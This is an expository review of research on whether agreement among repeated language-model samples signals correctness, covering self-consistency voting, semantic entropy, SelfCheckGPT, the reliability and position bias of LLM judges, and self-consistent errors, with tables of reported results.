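The last two columns start from the same sum but rank the cases in opposite orders because they use different divisors. Lyu and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of different answers, so a 6–4 split counts as nearly the greatest uncertainty that two answers allow. *HalluScan* divides by the logarithm of the number of samples, which is the same in every row, so the last column keeps the order of the original sum. Two papers can therefore both report "entropy" but differ on which questions are uncertain.

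### Checking long answers sentence by sentence

Two sampled biographies of the same person will almost never have the same meaning throughout, but they may agree on the birthplace and contradict each other on the birth date. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) therefore scores each sentence separately. The method generates one main passage at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. The best-performing variant prompts a language model to answer whether each of the 20 samples supports a given sentence in the main passage. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score. If 3 samples support a sentence and 17 do not, its score is 0.85.

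They tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. They measured the method's performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. Scoring sentences at random would give a result equal to the percentage of sentences in the category being detected.

| Score | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
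|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best variant) | 87.5 | 54.0 |
| Samples, checked by an entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Samples, checked by ChatGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 |

For whole passages, the correlation between the ChatGPT-checked score and the human ratings was 0.78, or 0.76 with only 4 samples. Checking each sentence against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, instead of against the samples, raised the correlation to 0.86. That gap suggests some false statements contradict an outside source without contradicting the model's other samples.

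### Eleven models on nine sets of problems

Lyu and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4, using nine data sets that covered maths word problems, multi-step questions, planning and family relationships. They scored confidence in the majority answer with the Brier score, where lower is better. The table gives the results for seven of the eleven models, averaged over subject areas and prompting styles.

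| Model | Agreement rate | Entropy score | FSD | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.514 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 |
| Olmo-7B, also trained on preferences | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

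All three sampling scores beat the best alternative for every model. The alternative was stated confidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, token probability for the open models, and, for Codex, the probability of the word "True" when the model was asked whether its own answer was true.

Some of these wins came against weak alternatives. A confidence of 50% on every question always gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the open models' token probabilities, which scored from 0.252 to 0.523, did worse than that constant guess. Codex and GPT-4 are better tests because their alternatives scored better than 0.25 and sampling still won. In the last row, the agreement rate itself scored 0.268, slightly worse than a constant 50%. Models are also hard to compare because the Brier score depends partly on accuracy. GPT-4's low scores may be due as much to more correct answers as to better calibration.

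Lyu and colleagues also tested discrimination on GSM8K, using macro-F1 to measure how well a cut-off on the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The sampling scores had more than twice the macro-F1 of stated confidence.

They found that three to five samples gave much better confidence estimates than one, and that the improvement usually levelled off after 15 to 20. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B, whose Brier score fell on every data set as the number of samples rose from 5 to 20, in one case from 0.202 to 0.152. Much of the improvement comes from reducing random variation. If a model's long-run agreement rate on a question is 0.6, the sampled rate is typically off by about 0.22 with 5 samples, 0.11 with 20 and 0.08 with 40.

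### Testing the assumption itself

All of these methods assume that right answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned the assumption into three statements about samples for the same question:

- Sim-Correct: a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
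- Sim-Separate: correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.
- Sim-Any: a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.

The researchers tested the statements on eight data sets, three for question answering, two for summarization and three for translating questions into database queries. For each question they drew 30 samples, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. In most tests, they measured the similarity of two answers as the number of words the answers shared divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They compared average similarities with a t-test, first over each whole data set and then over smaller and smaller groups of questions.

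All three statements held over whole data sets. The difference was in the predicted direction on all eight, and a second set of models gave the same result. Sim-Correct held most strongly, then Sim-Separate, then Sim-Any.

Sim-Any is the only one of the three that a user can apply without knowing the right answer. Suppose four of ten samples give the right answer and six give the same wrong one. Sim-Correct holds perfectly, since the right answers match each other and the wrong ones don't match them. Sim-Separate is a tie. Sim-Any fails, because each right answer matches three of the other nine samples and each wrong answer matches five. Sim-Correct, the best-supported statement, can therefore hold for a model that makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong.

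The evidence for Sim-Correct is also partly circular. In the question-answering and summarization tests, an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, and texts that resemble the same reference tend to resemble each other. The database query tests avoid this problem because a query counted as correct if it returned the right data.

Sim-Any was also much weaker for small groups of questions. On Natural Questions, a set of hard factual questions, correct answers were on average 0.22 more similar to the other samples than incorrect answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test confirmed Sim-Any in 60% of groups only when the groups contained an average of five or more questions. This is partly because one question supplies little data. Even so, the test supports a claim about averages, whereas a confidence score has to work for one question at a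 time.

Average similarity did fairly well as a confidence score. Its best version had a higher AUROC than token probabilities on all three datasets: 0.85 versus 0.75 on a set of conversational questions, 0.80 versus 0.74 on TriviaQA, and 0.76 versus 0.62 on database queries.

### Why training might produce calibrated agreement

A correlation between agreement and accuracy doesn't explain why a 70% agreement rate should mean a 70% chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for base models, which are language models before any post-training.

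Training penalizes a base model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on some group of questions, 70% of the model's samples share one meaning, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's agreement is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that training makes every such improvement that is easy to learn.

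The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict the meaning of its answer before it produces the first token. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a problem that takes ten lines of working. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when base models answer directly, but it does not imply good calibration for step-by-step reasoning or for models trained by reinforcement learning.

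More than 650 experiments fit these predictions. The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on maths, because the most common answer was almost always right but often made up a modest share of the samples.

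This last result seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues, who found that written reasoning improved the Brier scores of larger models. Part of the explanation is probably that reasoning makes answers more accurate, which also improves the Brier score. Temperature may also matter, because Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4, which would raise agreement rates that are too low at temperature 1.

### Few requirements, many samples

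The practical argument for agreement is that it needs so little. Wang and colleagues emphasize that voting requires no extra training and no human labels. Xiao and colleagues add that methods using only a model's outputs work on proprietary systems and survive upgrades to the model. A company that uses a model through a paid service can calculate an agreement rate on the first day, before it has a single checked answer. (With checked answers it could also recalibrate the score.)

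The main drawback is computation, since forty samples take about forty times as much as one. *SelfCheckGPT* is even more demanding, because comparing an eight-sentence passage with 20 samples requires 160 yes-or-no checks. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that this could be impractical and recommend the entailment model as a compromise that needs less computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) also treats the amount of computation that semantic entropy requires as the problem to solve.

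Software can draw fewer samples by using agreement to decide when to stop. If the limit is 40 samples and the first 21 all match, the other 19 cannot change the vote. A looser rule saves more samples. Suppose the software draws five samples, stops if they all match and otherwise draws the remaining 35. Suppose also that 60 of 100 questions are easy and the model gives its usual answer to them 98% of the time, while on the 40 hard ones it is split 60–40 between two answers. All five samples match on about 90% of the easy questions and 9% of the hard ones, so the average is about 20 samples per question instead of 40. However, each hard question has a 1% chance of stopping at the less common answer.

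Using agreement to decide when to stop sampling is easier to defend than the other uses. A stopping rule only has to predict how the full vote would turn out, so it can work well even if the agreement rate is badly calibrated. For the same reason, an early stop is not evidence that the answer is correct.

### What supporters concede about repeated mistakes

*HalluScan* interprets low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". Other papers are more cautious. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* describes semantic entropy as an indicator of confabulations, a subset of hallucinations in which a model makes something up. A false belief that the model picked up from its training data could produce the same answer every time. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* considers semantic entropy unreliable on its own, because small changes to a model can greatly alter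 the probabilities used to calculate it.

In a 2024 version of their paper, Lyu and colleagues warn that relying on the agreement rate alone can lead to overconfidence. FSD is meant to help when two answers are nearly tied, but it can't help when there is no second answer. Among their study's limitations, they list that it used one temperature and compared only final answers. Their advice to use FSD or entropy for models trained on human preferences rests partly on a comparison within a single model family.

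Xiao and colleagues found that all three of their statements held less strongly, on two of the three database-query sets, for a model with extra training on that kind of task. They suggest that wrong answers may vary less after such training. They also sampled at a mix of temperatures, which makes answers more varied, and found that the extra variety strengthened the result. Someone who samples only at a low temperature will probably get a weaker signal.

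If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, which researchers call a self-consistent error, its agreement rate and FSD are both 1 and its semantic entropy is 0. Lyu and colleagues' entropy score becomes zero divided by zero, and the natural convention is to set it to 1. Ten identical right answers would produce the same values.

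## The case for treating agreement as reliability only

People who design tests and surveys distinguish between whether a measuring instrument is reliable, meaning that it gives the same reading each time, and whether the reading is right. A bathroom scale that shows two kilograms too many every morning is reliable but wrong. On the measurement view, repeated runs of a language model test only whether its answers are reliable.

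In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), human annotators and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each annotated the same 50 research papers twice. The model's two rounds matched more closely than the humans' did, but the paper cautions against reading this as greater accuracy, because a model can repeat the same bias in every run.

### Reliability, sensitivity, performance and validity

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) released in May 2026, sets out four criteria for AI tools. Validity is whether the tool performs the intended task rather than one that merely resembles it. Performance is how well it does so, for example how often it matches human labels. Sensitivity is how much the results change when researchers slightly vary the prompt, data or model. Reliability is whether the same process gives consistent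 results under the same conditions.

A tool can give consistent answers and agree with human labels but still fail on validity. Suppose researchers ask a model to find hate speech and it flags swearing instead. It might do so in every run and under every reasonable prompt, so repeating the runs would not expose the problem. It might even match human labels fairly often if most of the hateful tweets in the sample contain swear words.

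Krippendorff, in *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, ranks three kinds of evidence. One coder's consistency over time is the weakest, agreement between separate coders is stronger, and agreement with a trusted standard is the strongest. Because trusted standards are rare, he recommends agreement between coders as the usual measure. Repeated runs of one model are comparable to one coder's consistency over time, so they provide only the weakest kind of evidence.

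Some papers infer more from repeated runs than this ranking allows. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99, and alpha between Llama and a GPT model was 0.80. The paper treats this consistency as a sign that its prompting works, and the models' lower agreement with crowdsourced labels as possible support for the hypothesis that the crowd workers' labels are noisy. Both readings may be right, but a bias that the two models shared and the crowd workers didn't have could produce the same numbers.

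### What instability costs

Much of the research on this question concerns judges, which are language models that grade or compare other models' output. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, argue that calibration can't make up for an unstable judge. In their example, a judge evaluates an AI system that finds tumours in medical images. Each run gives a different evaluation, so doctors don't know which one to trust, even though the confidence attached to each is accurate.

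Stability also matters because disagreement between runs sets a minimum error rate. If every item has one correct label, two runs that disagree can't both be right, so a judge whose two runs disagree on 20% of items must be wrong at least 10% of the time on average. Reliability is therefore necessary for high accuracy but not sufficient, since a judge whose runs never disagree could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

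The arithmetic and the tumour example both apply to single runs. The doctors could instead run the judge 20 times and take the majority verdict, which would be much steadier but might still be wrong. In an audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that repetition made a biased estimate more precise.

Researchers disagree about how much priority reliability deserves. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) checks a judge's internal consistency before comparing it with humans. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) rejects the assumption that reliability is the main constraint on a judge's quality, and presents a proof that reliability and validity, as it defines them, do not bound each other. It criticizes research that tests whether irrelevant edits to a text change the verdict. A judge that ignored the text would pass such a test.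 The limit on single-run accuracy still holds, though, when the runs are identical and each item has one correct label.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also object to making a judge look reliable by fixing the random seed or setting the temperature to zero. They call this "fixed randomness", because it keeps the output the same and hides the spread of possible verdicts. To measure that spread, they had three small models pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question. They then used McDonald's omega to estimate how much of the variation in the verdicts reflects a shared "true" judgment rather than noise.

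At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, depending on the judge and the questions. At zero it was necessarily 1 in every case. The exact values deserve little weight because omega suits numerical scores and the answer letters A to E have no natural order. The models are also from 2024. A more important limitation is that the "true" judgment is the verdict the repeats have in common, so omega counts any bias that a judge has in every run as part of it.

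Even a sound reliability coefficient may reflect the test items more than the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The model credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but missed only 0.1% of the points they contained. KR-20, a common measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations that held the model's overall error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers varied more in quality.

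KR-20 needs only one run, so it doesn't directly test agreement between repeats, but kappa between runs also depends on the mix of items. Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge itself requires either correct labels or varied prompts. Repeats of one prompt measure only sampling noise.

### The same tweets under twelve designs

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, kept the wording of the instructions constant but changed the design of the task. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech. The researchers asked for the two labels separately, or together in either order. They presented the tweets one at a time or in batches of six, with or without a request for a confidence score. A careful researcher might choose any of the twelve resulting designs. Batching, for instance, cuts costs by about 76%. Each model ran every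 design three times at temperature 1.

The median Fleiss' kappa across the three runs within a design was 0.91. To compare designs, Reiter and colleagues took the majority label from each design's three runs, which removes much of the sampling noise, and calculated Cohen's kappa between pairs of designs for the same model. The median was 0.76 between designs and 0.54 against the majority label from human raters. The table gives each model's average kappas.

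| Model | Between runs of one design | Between designs | With human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the least repeatable model and also the furthest from the human labels. Among the other six models, repeatability did not predict agreement with humans. Llama 4 had the highest kappa between runs but agreed with humans less than Llama 3.1 70B, whose kappa between runs was much lower. The correlation between repeatability and agreement with humans (the first and last columns) is about 0.8 across all seven models, but about −0.2 without Llama 3.1 8B.

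The designs also changed the totals a study would publish. For the same tweets, the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

Reiter and colleagues turned this variation into a margin of error. For offensive language, the usual calculation treats the 3,000 tweets as a random sample and gives a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points, or a 95% interval of ±1.5 points. Differences between runs add a standard deviation of only 0.36, which widens the interval to ±1.6. Task design adds 5.60, including effects specific to particular models, and the interval jumps to ±11.1. The choice of model adds another 3.25. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so the full interval is

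$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.36^2 + 5.60^2 + 3.25^2} = \pm 12.8 \text{ points}$$

For hate speech, the interval grows from ±1.7 to ±17.7 points. More runs would barely help, because the offensive-language interval is still ±12.8 without the run-to-run term. With ten times as many tweets, it would still be ±12.7 if the other terms stayed the same.

The wide interval describes how far an estimate might move if another team chose a different model and design from a similar pool. A team with good reasons for its design may regard ±12.8 as too pessimistic. Llama 3.1 8B probably also accounts for much of that width, since batching lowered its share of offensive labels by 20 points but changed the other models' shares by no more than 6. The kappas depend less on that model, and without it their medians are 0.92, 0.78 and 0.54.

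Human raters are sensitive to task design too. In earlier ratings of the same tweets, the standard deviation across five versions of the task was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For the models, it was 4.6 and 5.1 across the six designs that, like the human versions, didn't ask for confidence. But the human results couldn't have predicted the models' behavior, because asking for both labels together lowered the share of offensive labels by 6 points for humans and raised it by nearly 3 for the models.

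### What stated confidence tracked

When the design included a confidence score, Reiter and colleagues compared the score with four kinds of agreement. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for each.

| Agreement with | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same design | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Another design, same model | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| Human majority | 0.160 | 0.111 |
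| One human rater | 0.218 | 0.163 |

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would repeat a label better than it predicted whether a person would agree with it. The match was closest for a design other than identical runs, probably because the confidence scores were too low for identical runs. Llama 4, for example, stated an average confidence of 88% in its offensive-language labels, although those labels were almost identical across runs.

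The scores also depended on the design. Presenting tweets in batches of six lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, and just asking for confidence raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 points. Reiter and colleagues therefore argue that filtering out low-confidence labels can't replace comparing designs. But low confidence was often a useful warning that a label would change between designs. The AUROC for spotting these changes ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across models and labels, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.93 for both kinds of label. A researcher with limited time could reasonably check the low-confidence labels first.

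The study covers only two subjective concepts, and Reiter and colleagues note that tasks with clear right answers may be less sensitive. But they didn't vary the prompts' wording, which could add further variation.

### Stable judges that favour one position

A judge model that compares two answers may favor whichever comes first, or whichever comes second, and repeating the comparison in the same order will reproduce that bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models for this bias in *Reliability without Validity*. They also ran 17 of the models three to five times on the same comparisons, at temperature zero, and measured test–retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. Alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, and 0.913 on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct.

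Position bias here is the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first, after the judge had seen every pair in both orders. Two judges had both test–retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. The table shows them alongside three others, and its last column gives Cohen's kappa between each judge's verdicts and the correct ones.

| Judge | Test–retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Kappa with correct verdict, JudgeBench |
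|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.88 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.72 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench and had the largest position bias of all 21. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of its verdicts. Minimax M2.7 was the least repeatable on MT-Bench but had little position bias. Swapping changed about as many of its MT-Bench verdicts as Qwen's, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Minimax was also far more accurate than Qwen on JudgeBench.

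Norman and colleagues' own explanation makes the combination of high reliability and strong bias unsurprising, though they call it a paradox. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test–retest reliability and the greatest possible position bias. They recommend checking for position bias whenever test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95.

They also report that judges' exact agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But much of the gap probably comes from a difference in items, because the exact-match figures leave out the pairs that humans called ties, whereas the kappas appear to include them. On the same items, with chance agreement of one third, an exact match of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78. The reported kappas for judges at that level are around 0.48 to 0.51.

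### Judges that don't agree with themselves

High agreement across repeated runs isn't guaranteed. In *Rating Roulette*, the judges' alpha across three runs never exceeded 0.563 on MT-Bench. The same judges also did a simpler yes-or-no task, deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source article.

| Judge | Alpha across runs | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
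|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally. Turning off sampling would raise alpha to 1, but it didn't make any of the three judges more accurate. *Rating Roulette* calls this a loss of performance, but the differences from a single run are no larger than the standard deviation between runs, so "no gain" is the safer reading. The majority vote did improve accuracy.

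*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found similar instability in numerical scores. Two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from differences between runs on the same question.

Temperature explains only part of the contrast with Norman and colleagues, who set it to zero, because most of the models that labelled tweets for Reiter and colleagues were highly repeatable at temperature 1. Researchers therefore have to measure repeat agreement for their own model and task.

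### Whether this undersells agreement

Agreement is some evidence of correctness. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023), a model labelled each text at least seven times at a temperature of 0.6. Accuracy was 19.4 percentage points higher for texts that got the same label every time than for the rest.

More stable models also tend to be more accurate. The three judges in *Rating Roulette* rank in the same order on stability and accuracy. Among the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, test–retest reliability on JudgeBench correlates at about 0.3 with kappa against the correct verdicts, or about 0.6 without Qwen 3 8B. But someone choosing a judge by stability alone would have picked Qwen, which had the highest test–retest reliability on JudgeBench too.

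A defender of the measurement view can accept all of this. The researchers could detect the 19.4-point difference only because they had human labels. On a new task, the difference might be larger or might vanish, and you couldn't tell which from repeated runs alone.

The same caution applies to the human labels, because agreement between raters is also a form of reliability. For *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses with almost perfect agreement (an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters), which makes their ratings a steady reference. But *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that human judgments of generated text may lack validity, partly because studies define their criteria inconsistently. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that judging methods blind to the quality being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels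 in five public data sets. So a kappa of 0.54 with a human majority doesn't by itself show how often a model is wrong.

Errors are hard to find from disagreement alone when many items receive full agreement, as 85.1% of the labelled texts did in the 2023 annotation study. If the labels for those texts were 90% accurate, the rest would be 70.6% accurate. Out of 1,000 texts, about 85 errors would then have full agreement and about 44 would not, so checking every text on which the runs disagreed would still miss about two thirds of the errors.

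## The case that stable answers can hide uncertainty

On the measurement view, repeated runs don't test whether an answer is right. A stronger criticism is that repeated runs can mislead, because someone who sees the same answer ten times may stop doubting it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods of estimating a model's uncertainty measure how consistent its outputs are with one another, so they miss stable wrong answers and may create "a deceptive sense of safety".

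Samples from one prompt all come from the same probability distribution over answers, so comparing them shows only how spread out that distribution is. If a model has learned a popular misconception from its training text, it may put 99% of the probability on the wrong answer, and nearly every sample will repeat it. The samples then show almost no uncertainty, even though users have good reason to doubt the answer.

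In other cases the model's probabilities do reflect uncertainty, but sampling at a low temperature hides it. If two single-token answers are nearly tied, at 55% and 45%, ten samples at a temperature of 1 will all match only 0.3% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the likelier answer's probability rises to 88% and all ten samples match 28% of the time, while at a temperature of zero they always match.

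A model's overall performance limits how often it can be confidently wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) express this as a bound in *The Illusion of Certainty*. For a question with one right answer, they measure the model's error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives the right answer. The error is 0.01 when *p* is 99% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. If samples vary widely, no answer has a high probability, so the error can't be small. If they hardly vary, the error is tiny when the favoured answer is right and very large when it is wrong.

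Suppose the average error on a set of questions is 0.5, and the model puts at least 99% on a single answer for 60% of them. Each confident mistake adds at least 4.6 to the total error, so confident mistakes can make up at most 0.5/4.6, or 11%, of all the questions, which is 18% of the confident answers. A model with a lower average error would have a tighter bound, which is an argument for trusting agreement on questions with one right answer. But calculating the bound requires knowing the right answers, and a low average error on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a low average error on another.

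TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, is a difficult case for semantic entropy, which measures how widely samples spread over different meanings. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Its AUROC for separating the two was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. The test used just five samples per question, but more samples would not help where the model nearly always repeats the misconception.

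### Wrong in all fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such mistakes are. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if even one differed.

The experiments covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion, using questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of what larger models get wrong. If a small model made 100 self-consistent and 400 inconsistent errors, and a larger one made 100 of each,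 the larger model would be much more accurate, but its samples would agree on half of its errors instead of a fifth.

The number of self-consistent errors depends partly on the sampling temperature. If an answer has a probability of 80% at temperature 1 and only one rival, the chance that it appears in all 15 samples is 3.5% at temperature 1 and 40% at temperature 0.5. Some self-consistent errors are therefore probably cases where another answer had a fair amount of probability and a higher temperature would have revealed it.

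Tan and colleagues also tested how well four kinds of score separate errors from correct answers. They built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with the same number of inconsistent errors, and added equal numbers of correct answers to both. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two data sets.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Drop |
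|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.33–0.47 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.06–0.14 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition. A self-consistent error has the lowest possible semantic entropy, zero, so it can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts only half. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC of 0.46 on SciQ would then just mean that about 92% of its right answers were unanimous too. (Two of the eight values are slightly above 0.5, probably because the researchers used ten samples to calculate semantic entropy but 15 to define the errors.)

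The other scores don't compare samples, so their drops are more informative. Of these scores, token probability is the most closely tied to agreement between samples, since an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability. The drops in the last two rows are smaller but harder to explain this way. Errors that a model repeats also seem to resemble right answers in the model's assessment of its answers and in its internal activity. The classifiers still did much better than chance, so the internal activity contained some sign of error that the samples lacked. Adding evidence from a second model improved every classifier on self-consistent errors.

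Tan and colleagues do not settle on a cause for self-consistent errors. They mention widespread misconceptions in the training data as one possibility, but Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A misconception common enough to be in both models' training data should affect both more often than that. However, the Llama model is five times as large and probably got many of those questions right.

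None of the nine models was built to write long chains of reasoning before answering, but such reasoning doesn't remove the problem. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

Drawing more samples is unlikely to correct a wrong majority answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied batches of 32 or 50 samples in which the most common answer was wrong. They estimated how often a model gives each answer from its other batches on the same question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. For five models with downloadable weights, the simulations reproduced essentially all of the agreement on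 wrong answers. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% of it on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition maths. A wrong majority therefore mostly reflects a steady preference for one wrong answer, and a larger batch only measures that preference more precisely.

### Doubt that appears when something changes

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports a pilot study in which Llama 3 8B answered each question from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, ten times. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. The share in which all ten had the same meaning would be at least as high, since answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing.

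Training models to express one answer in many different ways made the wording more varied for all questions, but made the meaning less consistent mainly where the model was hallucinating. For Llama on SQuAD, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.705 to between 0.749 and 0.759, depending on the training method. Ordinary training without the added variety raised it to 0.720, which accounts for part of the gain. The rest suggests that the model was uncertain about some of the answers it had repeated, although the training may have created some of the new variation instead of revealing it.

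Changing the prompt can expose uncertainty that repeated sampling misses, without any retraining. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They then changed the text around the questions, for example by adding a hesitant request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then answered 4% to 14% of these questions incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal all six times under the original prompt, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

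The models seem to have retained the right answers. Shifting a model's internal activity towards the pattern typical of right answers corrected 13% to 21% of these errors, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

Simhi and colleagues also measured how certain the models were of these wrong answers. They used the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers still counted as certain, depending on the model, data set and measure. These certain errors tended to recur when the prompt changed, so they were not just noise. With semantic entropy, the certain errors under two types of prompt overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen errors.

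The 9% to 43% is a share only of the wrong answers on questions the model had shown it could answer. Errors made with certainty make up roughly one in twenty of all such questions at most. The study therefore shows that these errors exist and recur, but not that they are a large share of models' errors.

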